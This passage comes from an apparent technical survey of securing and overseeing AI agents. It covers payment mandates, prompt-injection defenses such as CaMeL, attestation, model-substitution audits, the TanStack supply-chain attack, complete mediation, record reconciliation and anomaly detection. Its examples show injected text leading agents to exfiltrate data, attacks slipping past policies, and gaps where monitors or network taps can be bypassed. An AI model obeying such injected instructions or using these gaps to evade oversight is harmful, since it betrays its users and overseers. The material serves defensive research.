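The AP2 specification also relies on the agent to enforce some rules, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker. For example, an agent must not present a second purchase under the same open mandate unless the first was rejected. *Provable Authority* (2026) reports that Lan and colleagues have added a mechanism that limits a mandate to one use. The current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

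PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, is developing a way for merchants and card issuers to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, was still calling for the industry to establish open standards of this kind.

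### The confused deputy

A confused deputy, a term from older computer security, is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, suppose a program is allowed to write to a protected file but its user is not. If the user names that file as the place to save some output, the program can damage the file because it doesn't separate its own authority from the user's.

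Language models are especially prone to this because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. The timber merchant's invoice could contain an instruction, in white type, to send the furniture maker's customer list to an outside address, and an agent that obeyed would use its own valid credential. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on text from an email with the authority of the person it works for. They recommend that other software make the authorization decision, with the model's proposal as an input.

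That software has to track what each source of text is allowed to determine. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a trusted directory gives Alice's address, and a document the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task. The directory supplies a fact the agent needs for an approved action, but the instruction would add a new action, and nobody authorized the document to do that. A check on the caller or the scope can't distinguish these cases, because the agent and its credential are the same in both.

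### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of where instructions and data came from. It uses two language models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes a short Python program that determines which tools the agent will call, and a separate quarantined model processes untrusted data without being able to influence that program. If the furniture maker asks the agent to pay the timber merchant's November bill, the planning model might write this:

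```
email = find_email(sender="the timber merchant", month="November")
bill  = quarantined_model(email, extract=["account", "amount"])
send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The planning model writes these lines before anyone opens the invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them. The hidden request for the customer list has no effect, because the quarantined model can't call tools and no line of the program sends the list anywhere.

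An attacker could still influence the values that the quarantined model extracts, as happens with the tampered invoice. CaMeL therefore attaches tags to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". The furniture maker could have a policy that denies any payment whose account number didn't come from the supplier file. The tag on `bill.account` shows that the number came from an email, so the interpreter would refuse the £4,200 payment.

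#### What the protection costs

This design stops attacks well but prevents a lot of useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared three defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads during simulated office tasks. It used adapters to run the published code for CaMeL and for Progent, which checks tool calls against policies.

| Defense | Successful attacks, of 629 | Harmless tasks completed, of 97 |
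|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 (30%) |
| Progent | 24 | 59 (61%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 (61%) |

CaMeL completed about half as many harmless tasks as the other two systems. All three had some protection, so the gap doesn't measure the full loss in task completion relative to an unprotected agent. The adapters may also have lowered CaMeL's score, and SecureClaw's own designers ran the test. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found the same pattern in separate runs. CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies on, but its task success fell sharply, and some injections succeeded when the policies were off.

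Two of the successful injections came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the tool it named. Anyone who could edit the file could therefore control the agent, even though the planning model never saw the file.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the extra steps in each task, which include writing the program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of useful work will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

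#### Payments that a document directs

*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a harder problem that better models may not solve. Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and one involved a payment whose details came from a document. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded this case from the threats CaMeL is meant to handle. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, four independently designed systems fail on the same few cases, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

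The furniture maker's instruction to pay an invoice is of this kind. The owner wants the agent to take payment details from a document, so a policy that refuses all such details would block honest invoices from new suppliers, while one that accepts them would let through the criminal's account number. The tags show that the number came from an email, but somebody still has to decide whether an email is a good enough source for payment details.

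A trusted source isn't always enough either. If the agent took the wrong account number from the supplier file and paid the timber bill to the upholsterer, a policy that checked only the source would allow the payment. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* addresses this problem with a system that compares arguments with the user's request.

#### Later designs

Several groups have built on CaMeL or addressed its weaknesses. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to systems of several agents, where one agent's output becomes another's input. *CaMeLoT* adds rules about the order of events and checks each plan against them before the plan runs. ToolFence checks where sensitive arguments came from and whether a call stays within a budget. SecureClaw lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. The comparison on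 AgentDojo suggests that this allows the agent to complete many tasks it would otherwise fail, but also lets a few attacks succeed. Zhou and Zhang also describe Prudentia, which gives the planner the policies in advance so that it can look for a plan they allow.

### Vague tasks and repeated approvals

All of these methods need somebody to state what the agent may do, but people usually state only what they want. Surapani and colleagues give the example "triage these tickets", which describes a goal but not the operations, objects, recipients or time limits that software could check. The furniture maker might tell the agent to "sort out this month's bills" before half of them have arrived, so nobody can yet list the amounts and account numbers. The agent may also discover halfway through that a bill is in dispute and that it needs to read old emails or contact the supplier.

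The required permissions also depend on the plan the agent chooses. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that prepares a report from approved records on its own machine with one that sends a larger set of records to an outside service. Every permission the second agent uses may be necessary for its plan, even though the task didn't require it. They suggest giving an agent limited access to explore first and having it request more once it has a plan. For the monthly bills, the agent could have permission to read all the invoices but not to pay anything, and then present a list of exact payments.

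Somebody then has to approve the list. If the agent asks before every tool call, a month with 40 bills could easily produce more than 100 requests, almost all of them correct, and a clerk may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. How quickly people stop reading is uncertain and probably depends on how often they find a mistake. Speed is a related problem. Otsuka and colleagues argue that an OpenID procedure that asks a person for consent during a transaction can't keep up with autonomous agents.

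Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold. The agent could ask once for approval of the 37 payments that match the supplier file and separately for the three that don't. The information shown in each request matters as much as the number of requests. If the screen shows £4,200, the timber merchant's name and the account number from the invoice, even a careful clerk who checks these against the invoice will find that everything matches. The clerk needs to see the old account number next to the new one, and a phone number for the merchant that didn't come from the invoice.

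## Proving which software and which model acted

A correct token with a narrow permission doesn't show what software is using it. The company that runs the payments agent may have switched to a cheaper model, or an intruder may have changed the program. *Beyond Training* lists ways an operator could cheat, including lying about which model is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of identity for AI systems, notes that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model on a tampered machine.

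### Remote attestation

The proof in remote attestation comes from the machine's hardware. This hardware usually provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected region that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. Phones use TEEs to protect keys and fingerprint checks, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing", according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

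Suppose the bank accepts payment requests only from a version of the agent that it has approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses remote attestation for a system that assesses grant applications, and the same procedure would work here:

1. When the TEE starts, the processor hashes the code and settings that it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
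2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The processor puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs the report with a key that belongs to the chip.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurement equals the expected value for the approved version.

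Without the nonce, the software company could save a report from when the machine ran the approved version and resend it after changing the program.

The IETF's RFC 9334 (January 2023) describes the roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier examines it, and the relying party, here the bank, acts on the result. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the hardware key, and somebody has to supply the expected measurement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) combines this architecture with packages of evidence about agents' actions.

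A report about a machine doesn't by itself show that a particular payment request came from it. To link the two, the program can create a signing key inside the TEE and put the public key in the report. The bank can then check each request against that key. This link to hardware also helps tell copies of a model apart. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run many instances of it, and that only a link to hardware can distinguish one instance from the rest.

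### What the measurement covers

If every check passes, the bank knows that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. An agent's model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) also need checking, because the same program behaves differently when any of them changes. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* compares all three with approved versions just before it runs an agent, and refuses the request if any differs. It did so only in a simulation, where the comparisons ran in the same process as the agent and produced no signed report. It also doesn't check again when the request reaches an agent in another office or company.

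A matching hash is useful only to someone who knows what software it stands for, but the software company may not want to show its code to the bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how an auditor can instead inspect the code and tie the audit to the code's hash. The bank then needs only the hash, but it has to trust the auditor's judgment.

The payment to the criminal would pass all of these checks. The invoice arrives as data after the TEE has started, and the approved model, with the approved prompt, copies the wrong account number from it. A hash of a model's weights also doesn't let anyone predict the model's choices. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can respond differently to the same input, so evidence of what an agent is can't guarantee its behavior.

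*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to extend attestation to behavior. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a scientific computing cluster satisfy constraints derived from its authorized job. It also looks for patterns across agents that share a cluster. It might catch an agent that reads files unrelated to its job. It would help the furniture maker only if one of the constraints concerned the source of account numbers.

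The operator may also attack the attestation itself. *Beyond Training* rated twenty ways of governing deployed AI systems and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on the kind of hardware used for remote attestation. The furniture maker is therefore probably better off if the software company rents its TEEs from a cloud provider than if it keeps the machines in its own building, where its staff can open them.

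### Rerunning the model

Many providers offer no hardware report, so their customers need another way to check which model they are getting. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its numbers with fewer bits). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Some deviations are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

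One check is to run the same input through a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs, but *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that even a correct computation may not match. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order inside a graphics chip depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same input through the model Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely next word.

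Engineers can remove some of these differences. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted a method for doing so, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *EigenAI* (2026) relies on bit-for-bit identical results, so that a simple equality test can settle a dispute about an output. However, Karvonen and colleagues note that identical results require the same model, software and type of chip on both sides. They expect that auditors comparing different companies' services will still need a tolerance.

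#### How DiFR sets the tolerance

A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software usually adds random noise to these scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a seed, a number that fixes the whole random sequence. If the verifier knows the provider's seed, it can add the same noise, and it will pick the same token unless its scores differ. For each token t that the provider reports, the verifier computes

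gap = (score of v + noise for v) − (score of t + noise for t)

where v is the token that the verifier would have picked. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If two tokens were almost tied, rounding can reverse their order, but the gap is then tiny. A different model produces more gaps and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold, which it sets beforehand using honest runs on acceptable hardware. The verifier can process the finished text in a single pass, which often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing the text did.

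Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the model the provider claimed to run almost perfectly. Compressing only the model's working memory is a subtler way to save resources, and detecting it reliably took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

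The tolerance also lets a dishonest provider make some changes undetected. When the honest runs of the largest model came from two types of chip, the threshold had to be so loose that the average gap no longer revealed a small increase in the randomness of the output. When the hardware matched, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the increase. An average could also hide one wrong digit in an account number. Karvonen and colleagues recommend tracking several statistics at once and found that those sensitive to rare, large gaps were better at detecting the smallest changes.

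A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a provider ran a computation correctly, would give a stronger guarantee. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Rerunning the model takes much less computation but requires its weights. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but a customer of a closed model has to rely on the developer, or an auditor the developer gives access to, for the rerun.

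### The odds of catching a substitution

Auditors usually rerun only a random sample of outputs. Suppose the auditor checks each output with probability p, and the provider has substituted k of them. The chance of missing any one substituted output is 1 − p, so the chance of missing all k is (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the auditor checks 1% of outputs and the provider has substituted 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

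| Substituted outputs | Chance that a 1% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

These chances are the same whether the 300 substituted outputs are among 30,000 outputs or three million, although the auditor has to rerun a hundred times as many outputs in the second case. The calculation assumes that the provider can't predict which outputs the auditor will choose, and that the auditor recognizes every substituted output it reruns. If the auditor recognizes only half, p is effectively 0.005 and the chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls to 78%.

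Sampling works well against a provider that cheats often. In an example from *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the auditor's test detects only 1% of the cheating responses it examines, with no false alarms. About 3,000 audits would still expose the provider with 95% probability, however many requests the service handles. If the provider cheated on only 0.1% of requests, the same test would need about 300,000 audits. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such rare substitution as both the hard case and the economically relevant one, because it saves the provider money while leaving most responses unchanged.

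Sampling is a poor defense against a single bad action. In an example from *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), an auditor tests 3 of 161 parts of a model's computation, so the sample has a 1.9% chance of including a single wrong part. If a substitute model sent one payment to the wrong account, a 1% sample would almost certainly miss it, and an audit that included it would normally happen after the money had gone. For rerunning to work as positive attestation, the bank would have to wait until each payment request had been checked before acting on it. Even then, the tampered invoice would pass, because the trusted copy of the model would make the same mistake.

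### Build provenance

Remote attestation has a further weakness, which is that the expected measurement may itself belong to a malicious program. If somebody slipped bad code into the payments agent before its release, the hardware would measure the bad version and the verifier would find that it matched. Build provenance addresses this with a record of which source code went into a software package and which build service produced the package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for such records. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels of assurance, above a Level 0 that requires nothing:

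| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes, but forging the record is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A service that also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets out of reach of the build steps | Tampering during the build |

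### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript libraries that developers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. One of them, react-router, is downloaded more than 12 million times a week, according to the security company Socket in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Installing one also ran a program that stole the victim's passwords and keys and tried to infect other packages the victim maintained.

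The malicious versions carried valid provenance. The records correctly named TanStack's source repository, build service and release workflow, and the signatures were genuine. The attacker had run code inside TanStack's release process and published under that process's identity. SANS Internet Storm Center called it the first documented attack of this kind on npm. A developer who checked only for valid provenance from TanStack would have accepted all 84 versions.

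TanStack had no internal alert for its releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. TanStack's *Postmortem* credits Ashish Kurmi, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, with detecting the malicious versions within 20 minutes. Its timeline also names a researcher with the username carlini, who opened a public report with a full technical analysis at about 19:50, nearly half an hour after the first batch of malicious versions and about 24 minutes after the second.

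StepSecurity's scanner examines every new release on the major package registries. Kurmi (2026), in *TanStack npm Packages Compromised*, reports that within minutes of publication it flagged one of the packages for four reasons:

- heavily obfuscated code
- an unusual script file in the package's top folder
- an installation step that fetched code from a git address
- text typical of programs that steal credentials

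*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), a longer account, adds that the package was 3.7 times as large as the last clean version and depended on code from a copy of the TanStack repository that somebody else controlled. The publisher's identity was the same in the clean and malicious versions. Everything that revealed the attack was in the packages' contents, which provenance does not assess.

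The attack was detected within half an hour, but that was too late for people who had already installed a package. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told them to consider their machines compromised. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the versions itself, because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that others depend on, and waiting for npm's staff added hours. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the attack spread to about 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack reached the company the same day, although investigators later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code it delivers to users.

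### SLSA's reply

Several reports, including Kurmi's, described the malicious packages as having Level 3 provenance. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. The attack relied on one build influencing another and on code inside a build reaching the signing identity, both of which Level 3 forbids. SLSA concluded that a Level 3 platform would have blocked this route.

SLSA conceded that a check for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have passed. But it noted that both release runs that published malicious packages had failed. Standard tools for checking provenance ignore whether a run succeeded. SLSA said an alert on packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

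The reply is convincing about this attack, but a user could not easily have acted on it beforehand. A developer who insisted on Level 3 would have rejected both the 84 malicious versions and TanStack's genuine releases, which came from the same Level 2 platform. Users may also struggle to tell the levels apart, since a security company that studied the packages closely reported the wrong level.

Level 3 would also leave other attacks possible. If a maintainer approved malicious source code, an isolated platform would build it and sign an accurate record. SLSA recommends further evidence for this case, such as proof that somebody reviewed the source. It also suggests that independent parties rebuild the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, a package that an attacker altered during the original build would differ from the rebuilt one. On GitHub, a project reaches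 Level 3 by using a shared build workflow, so its users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

The proposed alert is a form of anomaly detection, and it would have worked partly by luck. The runs failed because the malware broke TanStack's tests. TanStack writes that a more careful attacker could have published silently for hours longer, and that attacker would have left no failed run to trigger the alert. The alert would also have come too late for the first batch, which reached npm eight seconds before the first run ended. It could have prevented only the second batch, which came more than five minutes later, and only if software had suspended publishing automatically or somebody had reacted very quickly.

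Another defense, which Kurmi recommends and StepSecurity sells, is to refuse to install any new version of a package until it has been public for several days. The delay gives scanners time to find malware and requires no evidence about how the package was built.

The isolation that TanStack's build service lacked also matters for AI agents' receipts, so the signing key is safer in a separate gateway than on the computer where the agent runs commands. Putting the agent and the key in one TEE doesn't isolate them, because a TEE protects its contents from the rest of the machine but not from each other.

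## Finding actions that left no record

Keeping the signing key in a separate gateway stops a hijacked agent from forging receipts, but the agent may still take actions that produce no receipt. If the furniture maker has 40 valid receipts for November, they show that those 40 actions took place, but not that there were no others. That would require completeness, meaning that every action of the relevant kind appears in the record.

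### Missing receipts in Sello

An agent that avoids the services that issue Sello receipts leaves an empty log, but so does an idle agent, and the owner can't tell the two apart. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation.

Receipts can also exist without reaching the owner. An inclusion proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned every receipt the owner asked for. In Figuera's example, a log contains twenty matching receipts and returns ten, all of which pass every check. The cause may be innocent, because the search index can lack an entry that the log contains, or the owner may have searched the wrong log. Figuera describes three remedies:

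- **Signed exhaustive answers.** The log signs a statement that these ten receipts are the only matches among its first N entries. A dishonest operator can still sign a false statement, but if an eleventh receipt turns up later, the signature is evidence against the operator.
- **A full audit.** The owner downloads the whole log and searches it. The owner can also recompute the Merkle root and compare it with the one the witnesses signed, so the operator can't leave anything out. But a log of 100 million Sello receipts takes up about 47 gigabytes, and the furniture maker may want only 40 of them.
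- **Several logs.** The bank submits each receipt to several independent logs and the owner searches them all. A dishonest log can then hide a receipt only if all the others hide it too.

Sello's first version doesn't guarantee a complete set of receipts. Figuera advises anyone who needs a complete set, for instance as evidence for a regulator, to plan for one of these remedies, which help only with receipts that exist. If the agent paid the criminal through a money-transfer company that doesn't issue receipts, searching the logs wouldn't reveal the payment.

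### One checkpoint for every action

An overseer can instead make every action pass through one checkpoint, which writes a record before it lets the action proceed. This is complete mediation applied to records. If there is no other route, no action can happen without a record. The record has to come first because a gateway that forwards a payment before recording it could crash in between, leaving the payment unrecorded.

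The classic account of such a checkpoint is by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson and a panel of experts recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

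- Nobody can tamper with it.
- No program can avoid it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, fell short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

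*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies the same requirements to AI agents. It concludes that the monitor has to be outside the model, because untrusted text can override a rule in the prompt. Some designs still use a second language model to decide which actions to allow. Those decisions are less reliable because nobody can test a language model completely, but the record can still be complete if the code that intercepts and records each action is small and the agent cannot bypass it.

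### Shells, browsers and shared services

Agents can act in many more ways than a list of their tools suggests. Coding agents usually have a shell, a program that runs text commands, so one tool call can start a script that reads files, launches other programs and contacts websites. The log of tool calls may show only that "execute script" succeeded. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that filters that watch for particular programs don't solve this. For example, a rule that monitors only git, a tool for managing code, fails when the agent gets a similar result with other commands.

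In a browser, a tool call may be a click, and the web page determines whether that click opens a menu or orders 200 planks. Zhou and Zhang's system, ceLLMate, intercepts the browser's web requests instead of its clicks. Someone then has to specify which requests count as purchases.

Shared services cause a different problem because they can act later and from somewhere else. Suppose the agent uses the furniture maker's online bookkeeping service to schedule a payment for next Tuesday. The gateway records the request, but on Tuesday the bookkeeping company's computers contact the bank, and that call never crosses the gateway. If employees and other agents use the same bookkeeping account, the bank's record won't show who scheduled the payment.

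Recent designs for shells move the checkpoint down to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files and network connections. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these requests before the kernel carries them out and sends network traffic through a proxy. *Flowsh* (2026) runs each shell command in a fresh sandbox (a restricted environment) and lets commands pass data to one another only through channels it monitors. This approach covers far more than a log of tool calls, but the kernel's records are harder to interpret because an agent that writes a data analysis script looks the same in them as one that writes malware.

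Even a designer who tries to cover every path can miss some. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway inside Anima OS, an experimental operating system for agents. The gateway refuses all tool calls if the model that judges them is unavailable. The paper's first version stated that all 123 paths from agents to the system went through a check. A count in July 2026 found 59 paths, only 43 of which went through a check, and the revised paper withdrew the earlier claim. Ten of the other 16 were harmless because they only read information about the system or touched no protected resource. The remaining six could reach resources without a check, including the functions for fetching data and sending messages. The count did not cover attacks on the kernel itself.

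### 1,000 calls and 997 receipts

If an overseer can't be sure that a checkpoint covers everything, it can help to compare the checkpoint's record with a second, independently kept record of the same events. This is called reconciliation, and a bookkeeper does it when checking a company's accounts against its bank statement. It works only if different parties keep the records, because anyone who controls both can delete the same entry from each.

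Suppose the software company sends all of the payments agent's traffic through a network gateway, and most of the services that the agent calls issue receipts. (In practice the second record would more likely be the services' own logs.) One day the gateway records 1,000 outbound calls and the furniture maker finds 997 receipts. It matches them by the hash of each request, which the gateway can compute only if it sees the calls unencrypted. Three calls have no receipt:

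| Call | What the furniture maker finds | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No. 212 | The gateway recorded a timeout, and the bank has no trace of the request | The call never reached the bank |
| No. 640 | The receipt appears an hour later | The bank submits receipts to the log in the background |
| No. 871 | The agent uploaded two megabytes to a file-sharing site that issues no receipts | None, because no task required an upload |

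The first two calls are harmless, but the upload needs investigating. Without the gateway's record, the furniture maker would have had 997 valid receipts and no reason to look for an upload to a file-sharing site.

Suppose the agent also has an internet connection that bypasses the gateway, and uses it to make three more calls to the bank. The bank issues receipts for them, so before the late receipt arrives, the furniture maker has 1,000 receipts for 1,000 recorded calls. The totals agree, but three of the receipts are for unrecorded calls, and three recorded calls have no receipt. The furniture maker can find this only by matching the entries one by one. If the three extra calls instead go to services that issue no receipts, neither record contains them, and the furniture maker sees the same 1,000 calls and 997 receipts as before.

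Reconciliation can find an action only if at least one record contains it. The gateway's coverage depends on how the network is set up. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call as the only proxy between the model and the tool server, but this works only if the deployment leaves no other path. A firewall that blocks all of the agent's traffic except what goes to the gateway would help enforce this.

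AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, automatically compares two records from a single machine. It separately captures the agent's messages to and from its language model and the requests that the agent's programs make to the kernel. It links the two records by which program started which, by timing, and by shared details such as file names. In one test, a web page presented sending a file of user account details to an outside server as a step in building some software, and a coding agent sent the file. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's task. The recording slowed three programming jobs by an average of 2.9%. AgentSight doesn't block actions, and because one program captures both records, an intruder who controlled the machine could falsify both.

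### Accounting for a data center's computation

The same approach could apply to a whole data center. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya proposes a way for rival countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, such as one that permits only models on an approved list. One country, the prover, runs the data center. The other, the verifier, wants evidence of what the data center computes, and neither trusts the other's chips.

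Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. They send the verifier only hashes of it, so the verifier learns nothing about customers or trade secrets. The prover keeps the traffic and a manifest that matches each range of hashes to a piece of work, such as the answer to one prompt. The hashes commit the prover to this traffic, and the verifier would notice if a tap stopped sending them.

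The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the prover has to put the original traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own building. The prover, the verifier and a third party each choose at least one of these computers. The computers check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the computation and examine whether the agreement permits it, and they release a result only if their results match. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different output, or the computers' results differ, the two countries investigate.

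Cankaya calculates that 3,000 random checks without a failure give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. Even 0.1% can be a lot of computation, since the paper's reference fleet of 200,000 AI chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million.

The sample also covers only traffic that crossed a tap. The verifier can look for hidden work by comparing the recorded computation with what the hardware could have done. If a group of servers can produce a million tokens a second and the records account for 700,000, the other 300,000 are idle capacity or hidden work. To help tell which, Cankaya suggests simulating how full the memory was and how busy the processors were. The verifier could also fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it under a deadline. A server that had kept space for a hidden model would have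 to fetch some pieces from elsewhere and would answer late. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

Much of this remains unproven. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that response times over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and leaves open whether the prover can explain all outgoing traffic by what came in. The prover might also send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers keeping such channels below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take more than a century, but well over a million words of text could leave every day. It is also unclear how much hidden work is practical at such speeds. The taps also can't reveal anything about data centers the prover never declared.

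### When a gap is an alarm

If every action has to pass a checkpoint that blocks whatever it can't record, nobody needs to interpret a gap in the record. Without such a checkpoint, a gap may mean that something is wrong, and somebody has to investigate. Positive attestation then becomes a form of detection, with the same problem of false alarms. A mismatched hash in Cankaya's system could come from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a fault in the checking software. A prover who can always blame a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the two countries test the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

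Figuera suggests heartbeat receipts to make gaps easier to notice, though Sello doesn't yet include them. Certain services would issue a receipt at fixed intervals whether or not the agent had called them. If each service sent one a minute, the furniture maker would expect 1,440 a day from each, and an hour without any would mean either an outage or that somebody was suppressing receipts. The operator could also drop the heartbeats, so as a partial fix Figuera would have services send some of them directly to the owner. However, heartbeats show only whether receipts from those services are getting through. They would all still arrive if the agent uploaded the customer list to a site that issues no receipts.

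## How detectors of abnormal agent behavior work

An overseer with a full record of an agent's actions still has to find the harmful ones. A coding agent can make thousands of tool calls in a day, so software usually does the first search. Almost every detector follows the same five steps:

1. It collects a trace, which is the record of one run of the agent, with its tool calls, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning.
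2. It represents the trace in a form that it can compare with others, such as a count of payments, a sequence of tool names or a list of numbers that stands for the text.
3. It computes a score for how abnormal or suspicious the trace is.
4. It compares the score with a threshold.
5. If the score is too high, it responds by alerting a person, pausing the agent or revoking its credentials.

### The tampered invoice and a simple baseline

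A baseline is a description of normal behavior that a detector learns from past traces. Suppose a detector represents each of the furniture maker's payments by its amount, its date and whether the agent has paid the account before. Past timber bills averaged £4,050, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of £300. The new bill is (4,200 − 4,050) / 300 = 0.5 standard deviations above the average, so the amount is normal, and so is the date. But the last 24 payments to the merchant all went to one account, and this one would go to another. The detector gives the new account a high score and flags the payment.

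Suppose five other suppliers really do change banks during the year. Each sends a bill with a usual amount, a usual date and a new account, so the detector gives these five payments and the fraudulent one about the same score. Any threshold will therefore flag either all six payments or none. If it flags them, someone has to phone all six suppliers to find out which change is false.

### Thresholds and responses in practice

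What a detector should measure depends on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud business, suggests counting outgoing emails for a customer-support agent and executed commands for a coding agent. It warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections.

AWS also recommends that software respond by first saving a copy of the agent's memory and open sessions for investigators, then blocking everything the agent's credentials allow, and then warning other systems that depend on the agent. Stopping the program isn't enough, because somebody could restart it with the same identity and permissions.

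Detailed analysis of every trace takes a lot of computation, so some detectors work in layers. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service in which simple statistical models flag unusual sessions, a slower analysis evaluates those sessions and explains the result, and a last layer examines individual tool calls. If the simple models don't flag an attack, it may never reach the other layers. The service analyzes logs while the agent keeps running, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also doesn't hold back an action such as a payment until the analysis is finished.

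### Learned baselines

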